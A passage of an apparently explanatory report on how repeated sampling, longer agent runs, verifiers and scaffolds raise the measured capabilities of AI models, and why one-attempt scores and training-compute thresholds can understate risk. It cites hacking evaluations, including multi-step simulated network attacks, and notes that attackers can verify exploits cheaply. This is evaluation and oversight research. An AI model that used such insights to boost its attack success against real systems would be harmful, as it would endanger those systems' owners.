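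This lets evaluators forecast the success rate over many attempts with less compute. They can run a moderate number of attempts, fit a distribution to the success rates on individual tasks and use it to calculate coverage at higher k. On artificial data with a known answer, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error in the exponent was about ten times smaller than with the usual method of extending the curve. The usual method would need 100 to 10,000 times as much inference compute to reach the same accuracy. But the forecast depends on the tasks that the model never solved in the sample, and the evaluator has to assume how p is distributed among them. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested forecasts based on 256 attempts against measurements at up to 4,096. The forecasts were accurate near 256 attempts, but their dependence on unsolved tasks limited them at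 higher numbers. Such forecasts are useful for choosing how many attempts to test, but are weak evidence that a model is safe at a much larger number.

### Whether models keep their ranking as attempts increase

Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape. To reach the same coverage, a weaker model in a family needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts a stronger one needed. If that held for all models, one-attempt scores would at least rank them correctly by their coverage over many attempts.

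The model that scores higher with one attempt per task can score lower with many. Suppose model A has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of five tasks out of ten and no chance of solving the rest, while model B has a 10% chance on each of eight tasks and no chance on the other two. At one attempt, A scores 45% and B scores 8%. B overtakes A at the tenth attempt, and at 100 attempts B scores 80% and A scores 50%.

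In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the answers. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve. A distilled model did better than the base model throughout.

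Compute thresholds rank models by cumulative training compute, which always puts a trained model above its base model. If Yue and colleagues are right, that order is wrong for anyone who can run a few hundred attempts.

Other researchers have disputed the finding in several ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that base models often reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, which pass@k counts as a success. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

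Yue and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They checked by hand the hardest problems each model had solved in a school mathematics set, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25. They also saw the same reversal in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is close to impossible. The objection matters even less for misuse, since working malware does the same damage whether or not the model reasoned correctly when writing it.

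Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argued that the result doesn't apply to agents. They measured pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction with the environment. T matters because some questions need two searches in sequence, the second depending on what the first found, and no number of one-search attempts can replace that sequence.

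On questions of this kind, a trained 7-billion-parameter agent and its base model did about equally well with one attempt, and the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference too small to rule out chance. The experiment shows that the base model doesn't always do better than the trained agent when both get many attempts, but it is weak evidence that training expands what agents can do.

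Yang re-examined whether the curves in the original comparisons really cross. Showing a crossing requires evidence that the trained model is ahead at some small k and behind at some larger k, and the estimates at neighbouring values of k aren't independent because they come from the same attempts. Yang tested nine trained models on 1,000 problems, including four models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for all four appeared to cross, but only one of the nine models passed the test, and it did so narrowly and without a correction for testing nine models. The other crossings may still be real, because a test with 1,000 problems would often miss a small one. Yang calculates that adding problems helps much more than adding attempts per problem.

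Whether a crossing appears can also depend on the token limit. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, Yang found no crossing with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000, all on the same problems. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for the trained model.

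With the limit at 32,000 and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did start ahead of their base models and then fall behind as attempts increased. DeepScaleR was 7.6 percentage points ahead of its base model at one attempt and 2.0 points behind at 128. The results did not support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. Yang also trained several small models from one base and tested them on 3,000 problems. All four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a model trained on worked examples stayed ahead throughout.

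Yang traced the losses to a small group of problems. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. The trained model likewise failed on about 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. On average, training improved the chances of solving hard problems, so the reversals come from a few abilities that it nearly removed.

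Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a theoretical reason for such losses. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed list of strategies, with training shifting probability among them. If each strategy is the only one that solves some problem, then any gain in the average one-attempt score must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, the base model must overtake the trained model given enough samples. If a successful strategy also solves the hardest problems, the base model need not overtake, which could explain why some never do. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, but largely assumes this by fixing the list of strategies, which prevents training from creating a new one.

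The reversals therefore occur in only some models, and those Yang could confirm on new problems were only about two percentage points. They are much smaller than the gains from sampling, and all the evidence comes from models of up to 32 billion parameters tested on ordinary problems rather than dangerous ones. Still, because they occur, one-attempt scores can't be used to rank models by risk unless someone has checked that the ranking holds at the number of attempts a determined user would make.

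### Finding the correct attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if nobody could tell which one it was. To benefit from 1,000 attempts, a user needs a verifier, meaning a way to tell correct attempts from wrong ones. In Brown and colleagues' tests on one mathematics set, the share of problems that the smaller Llama-3 model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers had to choose one answer, by taking the most common one or by scoring the candidates with a separate model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer can't work when the model finds the correct one only once in a thousand attempts.

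A verifier that checks each answer separately does better, but its errors set a limit. Suppose a model has p = 0.001 on a task, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts there will be about 100 correct answers and 99,900 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepts 999. Only 100 of the 1,099 accepted answers are correct, or about 9%. In general, if f is the false-positive rate:

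share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Making more attempts doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many correct answers, but also ten times as many wrong ones that the verifier accepts. To raise the share to half, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%, the same as p. A second check with its own 1% false-positive rate would raise the share to 91% if its errors are independent of the first one's. Running the same check again usually adds nothing, because it makes the same mistakes. A verifier that rejects some correct answers does less harm, since the user can make up for it with more attempts.

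Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on two sets of simple programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some weaker models did this so often that, even with unlimited attempts, they couldn't match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o.

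When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong program that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute was free. Problems that still have no accepted answer after many attempts tend to be hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are more likely to be wrong. The effect came mainly from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the best number of attempts.

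Some attackers can try several of the answers the verifier accepts, so its errors limit them less than they would limit someone who had to rely on the first. In the example with p = 0.001, a person without a verifier would need about 1,000 real trials on average to find a correct answer. With the imperfect verifier, they would need about 11. Whether 11 trials are feasible depends on the task.

### Which dangerous tasks come with their own check

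Many hacking tasks have a nearly perfect verifier. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to obtain a hidden piece of text from a computer system, and software can immediately check whether the text is correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used this check for 71 such tasks. It used another language model to grade answers to medical questions and most expert-knowledge questions, which have no comparable check. The paper also found that letting a model resubmit its answer raises scores.

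Outside tests, an attacker with a private copy of the target software can run each candidate program against it to see whether it works, at almost no cost and without anyone noticing. For this kind of task, pass@k is close to the success rate the attacker would achieve. Attempts against a live system are riskier, since a failure may alert the defenders.

Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback. A novice who asks a model for help with a biological procedure often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and testing an answer takes materials, equipment and time. The 11 trials in the example would take 11 minutes on a computer at a minute each, but most of a year in a laboratory at a month each. An experiment may also fail because of poor technique rather than bad instructions, so the novice could discard a correct answer. Software can predict the results of some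 biological work, but it is an imperfect verifier.

If an evaluator asks a model 1,000 times for help with a laboratory task and has an expert pick the best answer, the result measures what the model could do for someone with that expert's knowledge. It is an upper limit on what the model could do for a novice working alone.

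## How measured capability rises with longer runs

Independent attempts can't build on one another, so if the first of 500 short attempts fails at the last step, the next one starts from scratch. The second evaluator in the earlier example used the same 50 million tokens on a single run, so the model could explore the system, see the results of its actions and correct its mistakes. Researchers call lengthening a single run serial scaling, and they call repeated sampling parallel scaling.

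Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If it never checks its work, it finishes the task with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. If it instead notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and gets one more try at each step where it noticed one, its chance per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 98.1%. Its chance of finishing rises to 68%, although it repeats only about 9% of the steps. Ten independent runs without checking would give a 73% chance of at least one success, but would take ten times the work of one run. Checking also uses tokens, so the real difference in compute is smaller. A model that notices only one mistake in ten would finish just 15% of the time.

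At the other extreme, some tests require models to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes under this restriction, meaning that it would complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person 3 minutes. The margin of error is wide (0.8 to 62 minutes).

### How compaction keeps a long run going

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's record of commands and results fills the window long before the agent has used 50 million tokens. Compaction lets the run continue by replacing the older part of the record with a summary, usually one that the model writes itself. The model then works from the summary and the most recent steps, though it may lose a detail that turns out to matter.

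McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacted the record when it passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, compacted at 90% of the window. Its software tried the model provider's own compaction method first and fell back on a summary.

Token budgets in these tests include the text that the model re-reads at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, and compaction cuts the record to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 130,000. The model then takes 110 steps between compactions and reads an average of 75,000 tokens per step, or about 8 million between compactions. A budget of 50 million tokens lasts about 670 steps, with six compactions, and only about 670,000 of those tokens are new text. The rest is re-reading, which takes little compute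 with caching.

### The first results, on hacking tasks

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) compares models released before November 2025 with models released that month. AISI and the security company Irregular each used their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than evaluators usually gave. Larger limits had rarely changed results before, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long stretches.

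Both groups of models did better with larger token budgets, and the newer models gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

In an example from AISI, a model might succeed 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. The budget rises 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. If the trend continued, gaining another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

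The runs were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. An evaluator who needs many tasks and several repeats pays much more in total, but an attacker with one target may need only a few runs.

AISI named several limits to the evidence. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give precise success rates. All the tasks involved hacking. AISI also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, though models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget.

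### Measuring the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to other fields in June 2026. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software engineering problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). They also reused AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models. The newest model dated from April 2026.

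Each model ran five times on every task in the five main benchmarks under each of two conditions. In the first, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the second, it reported whether the answer was correct, or gave a partial score on HealthBench, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run early if the model kept submitting answers that another language model classified as the same.

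To get a curve rather than a single score, McFadyen and colleagues took the best score s that each run achieved and the number of tokens κ it had used when it first achieved it. The score of that run at a budget of t tokens is:

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. If three of four runs first reach a correct answer at 1 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and the fourth never does, the curve rises to 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 3 million and 75% at 20 million. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget, as long as the model doesn't adjust its pace to its token limit.

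A curve of this kind can't fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it. The curves therefore show the success rates a user with a good verifier could get.

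### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table gives each benchmark's average gain from its usual budget to the largest one tested. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, since scores have more room to rise when the budget grows 78-fold than when it less than doubles.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
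|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points with a budget increase of only 37%. The curve was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, while SWE-Bench Pro's was nearly flat and HealthBench's was flat throughout. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

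A month later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The earlier gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points were smaller because they were measured from larger starting budgets. Published tests of TerminalBench correspond to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and those of SWE-Bench Pro to about 0.5 million to 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of each range, while the July figure of 25% starts near the bottom and so includes most of the rise within the usual range.

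For TerminalBench, the top of the range, 7.3 million tokens, also overstates the budget used in normal practice. It corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest for any task in the benchmark, but the median limit is 15 minutes. An evaluator who follows the benchmark's rules therefore stops most tasks well before that point, and would see scores rise by more than 1.3 points if they raised the budget to 10 million tokens.

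### When a curve counts as flat

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. They estimate this rate from the last doubling of the budget:

rate = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

A curve counts as flat if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. This standard is strict because one or two successes during the last doubling can make a curve count as rising. On Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 questions and five runs each, two such successes add 0.4 points. On FrontierMath, one success in 60 runs adds 1.7 points.

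By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while the newer models mostly kept improving. Most models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam had flattened by 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HealthBench, every model's score flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

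Some of the curves are flat because runs stopped early, when the model was repeating itself. Repetition ended between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. A higher token limit could not have helped these runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one simple scaffold. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of the unsolved runs with feedback used up their token budget.

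HealthBench is the nearest of these tests to biology, but its flat curve is weak evidence that longer runs add little to biological risk. The benchmark assesses medical advice, and the models had no tools to look anything up or run an analysis. Scores did rise on Humanity's Last Exam, which also tests expert knowledge without tools.

### More answers or more thinking

A longer run can improve the score simply because the model submits more answers. On all five main benchmarks, the success rate rose between the first submission and the last, by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Some of the apparent serial scaling is therefore closer to repeated sampling within one run, especially on Humanity's Last Exam, where models tended to make many short attempts.

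Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on that same benchmark, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success for the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, though, models got 90% of their improvement by the fifth submission with feedback, compared with the fourteenth without it.

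These gains would mean little if the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam often accepted wrong answers, because each of the 13 attempts would be another chance for a wrong answer to be marked correct. McFadyen and colleagues therefore had two stronger models regrade a sample. The original grader had accepted one of the 2,186 answers that both models considered wrong.

On HealthBench, scores rose by 14.2 points when models could resubmit their answers, but barely rose with a larger token budget. The two results are compatible because models got 90% of the improvement within three submissions, and three short medical answers take few tokens.

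### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used the same runs to study how best to divide a fixed token budget. With 10 million tokens, for example, an evaluator can make one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The table compares the two approaches at the largest budget for each benchmark and gives the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

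| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |

On the two question-answering benchmarks, splitting the token budget across ten runs beat a single run at all but the smallest budgets. On the other three, where the model works step by step in an environment, splitting helped only near the largest budgets tested. A run too short to finish the task can't succeed however many times the model repeats it. The comparison somewhat favours ten runs, because a single run stops early if the model starts repeating itself, which leaves the rest of its tokens unused.

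Newer models benefited less from splitting a budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the largest budget. A test made up of many short runs therefore becomes a poorer substitute for one long run as models improve.

In other experiments, the results depend on how long one attempt takes and whether the model gets feedback. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80% of them by sampling several answers and keeping the best, and 58% in a loop where it revised its work after feedback. With 20,000 tokens, the loop solved nearly all of them. Sampling never exceeded 87%, and reasoning without feedback levelled off at about 73%, or 87% when the researchers divided its budget more generously. Several attempts at these small tasks fit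 into 1,000 tokens, but the loop needed room for several rounds of feedback.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that on competitive programming problems, checking and refining one solution for up to 16 rounds beat generating separate solutions at every token budget. The gains from refinement eventually levelled off too. The best results came from running all 16 rounds first, then adding parallel runs of 16 rounds each. The highest score from either method alone may therefore understate what the model can do when a user can combine them.

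### How the budget changes a time horizon

AISI tracks progress on hacking by estimating the time horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports a February estimate that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit this low partly to make models comparable over time, and partly because without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons.

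In the July publication, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gained more, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about 2.9 months.

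The results show that the best models can do much longer tasks than they complete within the 2.5-million-token limit, but the 14-hour horizon is uncertain and could be, say, 10 or 20 hours. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything it tested. Most of the task lengths are also experts' estimates rather than measured times.

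### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long typically needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Tasks varied a good deal around this trend.

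AISI illustrates the relation with a one-minute task that takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that takes millions and a week of work that takes billions. Token use in these examples rises faster with task length than the fitted exponent implies. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even with an exponent of 1, if an hour-long task took 5 million tokens, a week-long task would take 200 million. Some very long tasks may take billions, but that doesn't follow from the fitted trend.

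The relation helps explain why scores rise smoothly with the logarithm of the budget. If a benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, each larger budget lets the model complete longer ones. If the tasks' token requirements were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100,000 and 100 million, each tenfold increase in the budget within that range would add a third of the tasks. Above 100 million, the curve would be flat because no task would need more tokens. A plateau can therefore come from the choice of tasks as well as from the model's limits.

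Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, studied the individual tasks behind such a curve. Raising the chance of success on a hard task from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many independent attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues found that in long runs, the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies relatively little on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until the token budget nears the necessary amount and then rising quickly.

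A score of zero at a low budget is hard to interpret. A model that usually needs 20 to 40 million tokens to solve a task will fail every time at 2.5 million, just like a model that could never solve it. Jorgensen and colleagues also found it hard to predict from older models' performance which new tasks a new model will solve. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks, so which of two models does better can vary from task to task.

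### The longest runs

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial system. Performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute and did not plateau. The corporate network attack, AISI's The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded no completions.

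Later tests used up to 100 million tokens. By May, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on it, and two stopped improving: Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score, apparently because it couldn't get any further, and Mythos Preview at a high one, because few steps remained. The network had no active defenders and the models started with access to it, so these results don't show how often an attack on a defended company would succeed.

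Still longer runs come from software engineering. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that METR co-developed and funded, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and test its own version as it goes. Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results in April under a subtitle claiming that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

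Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same program. A single run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task. A cap that low would have stopped both runs near the beginning.

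Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June with a 56% success rate, but The Decoder noted that every model still failed the most complex tasks. Models have probably seen some of the original programs during training, which may raise their scores. When Epoch AI screened for memorisation, models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, but it couldn't rule out that memorisation affected the results.

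Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. For the model in the earlier example, that many tokens would take at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 1/4,500 of its training compute.

### Spending more, or doing larger tasks

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why a model may use more compute. The model may be doing a larger task, which would also take a person longer, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for the second.

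Redwood Research expects each model to have a range in which doubling its budget roughly doubles the length of task it can do, just as doubling a person's hours would. Beyond that range, further spending helps less and less. For a better model, the first range extends to larger budgets. If most progress extends this range, longer runs don't make AI more expensive relative to human work, contrary to what Ord has argued. Redwood Research suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they explain the distinction without testing it.

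Both of Redwood Research's effects appear in AISI's figures for hacking, and the larger one is that the model does longer tasks. Raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, made the frontier horizon about seven times longer, bringing it to 14 hours. The limit per hour of human work rose nearly threefold, from about 1.25 million tokens to 3.6 million. This breakdown is only approximate, since many runs end before the limit and the 14-hour horizon is uncertain.

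A threshold on training compute measures neither effect, but the two differ in who can benefit. If a model does longer tasks at a small fraction of human cost, almost anyone who lets it keep working can use that ability. If the gain comes from spending ever more on the same task, only well-funded users will get most of it.

### Where longer runs stop helping

Given more time on a task, people usually keep improving for longer than agents do. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) draws agents' curves as flattening sooner, and says this is accurate for most tasks today but could change. AISI's March publication also cited METR's results as a reason to doubt that large budgets help with all software engineering tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's nearly flat curve at 30 million tokens supports that doubt, but results on TerminalBench and MirrorCode show that longer runs do help with some software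 tasks.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern on open-ended tasks, where a solution can always be improved. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, until continuing a run helped less than using the same tokens for independent attempts. Human contestants in past competitions improved at an increasing rate. The point at which an agent slowed was a useful guide to when to divide the remaining budget among new sessions.

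Ruiloba Portilla also found plateaus among models from every release period she examined, but the largest token budget that still improved results was higher for newer models. A model below a training threshold therefore can't keep improving indefinitely with longer runs. The point where it stops improving depends on the model and the task, and an evaluator who bases this year's token budget on last year's plateau may stop the test too early.

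## How scaffolds change what a model can do

How long a run stays useful depends partly on the scaffold. A better one can sometimes stop a model from repeating itself, which ended many of the runs in McFadyen and colleagues' tests. (Many recent papers call a scaffold a harness, but the two words mean the same thing.)

On its own, a language model takes in one piece of text and produces another. It can't run a program, look anything up or remember its last answer. This makes it poorly suited to tasks that take a long time, have many subtasks or involve trial and error (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). A scaffold makes up for this by calling the model repeatedly and acting on its output. The scaffold's code also determines how the agent recovers from errors and when it stops (*Grow the Harness, Not the Context*,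 2026).

### The parts of a scaffold

Tools help a model with tasks it does poorly by writing text alone. To multiply two long numbers, a model has to predict the digits of the answer, but with a calculator it only has to enter the numbers correctly. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. It did better on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates than GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, but its translations hardly improved.

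A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to provide memory by sending it a record of the work so far. When the record outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to choose what to keep. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment by Lewis in which managing this text better nearly doubled the score of a small model with a 20,000-token window. A scaffold can also store skills. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves the programs it writes for simple actions and reuses them in more complex ones.

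A planning loop keeps the model working toward its goal. AutoGPT, a popular early scaffold, had GPT-4 write a list of subtasks, rank them by priority, store them and work through them.

A checking step catches mistakes before later work builds on them. In the earlier 20-step example, noticing nine in ten mistakes raised the model's chance of finishing from 12% to 68%. The scaffold can run tests or have the model review its own work. A scaffold called Reflexion gives the model the result of its last action, prompts it to explain how it could have done better and includes the reply in the next prompt.

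Some scaffolds use several copies of a model, or several different models. One model can divide the job and give each of the others only the text it needs, so no single context window has to hold everything. Another can review the result without having seen the reasoning behind it, which may make it less likely to repeat a mistake.

Adding parts to a scaffold doesn't always raise a model's score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites another experiment in which restricting an agent's tools changed the cost of its runs but left its pass rate about the same.

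### Compute-equivalent gain

Scaffolds raise scores by some number of points, while compute thresholds count FLOP. Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure that connects the two. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as a given enhancement does:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the enhanced model, and C′ is the training compute an unenhanced model would need to get the same score. Ideally, both models come from the same family and make the best use of their training compute.

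Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test, and a larger model from the same family, trained with 10^25 FLOP, scores 52%. If a scaffold raises the smaller model's score to 52%, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10. On this test, the smaller model now performs like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, but a regulator would still count only the 10^24 FLOP used to train it, which is a tenth of the European threshold.

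When no larger model matches the enhanced model's score, one can estimate the compute-equivalent gain by assuming that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If ten times as much compute adds 12 points, an enhancement that adds 6 points has a gain of 10^(6/12), or about 3.2. Davidson and colleagues applied this method to a technique that raised a model's mathematics score by 8 points. About 200 times as much training compute had added 20 points, so they estimated the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8.

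Compute-equivalent gain is misleading when extra training compute barely raises the score. If a tenfold increase in compute added only one point, a 12-point improvement would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10^12. That number would only show how little training compute affects the test score. The measure is also meaningless for tasks that a model can't do at all without a scaffold, such as browsing the web. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most of the scaffolds they surveyed.

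### Estimates of the gain

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers rather than running their own experiments. They could often give only a lower bound, based on an enhanced model beating a larger one without the enhancement. The table shows some of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost (share of original) | Inference cost (multiple of original) |
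|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

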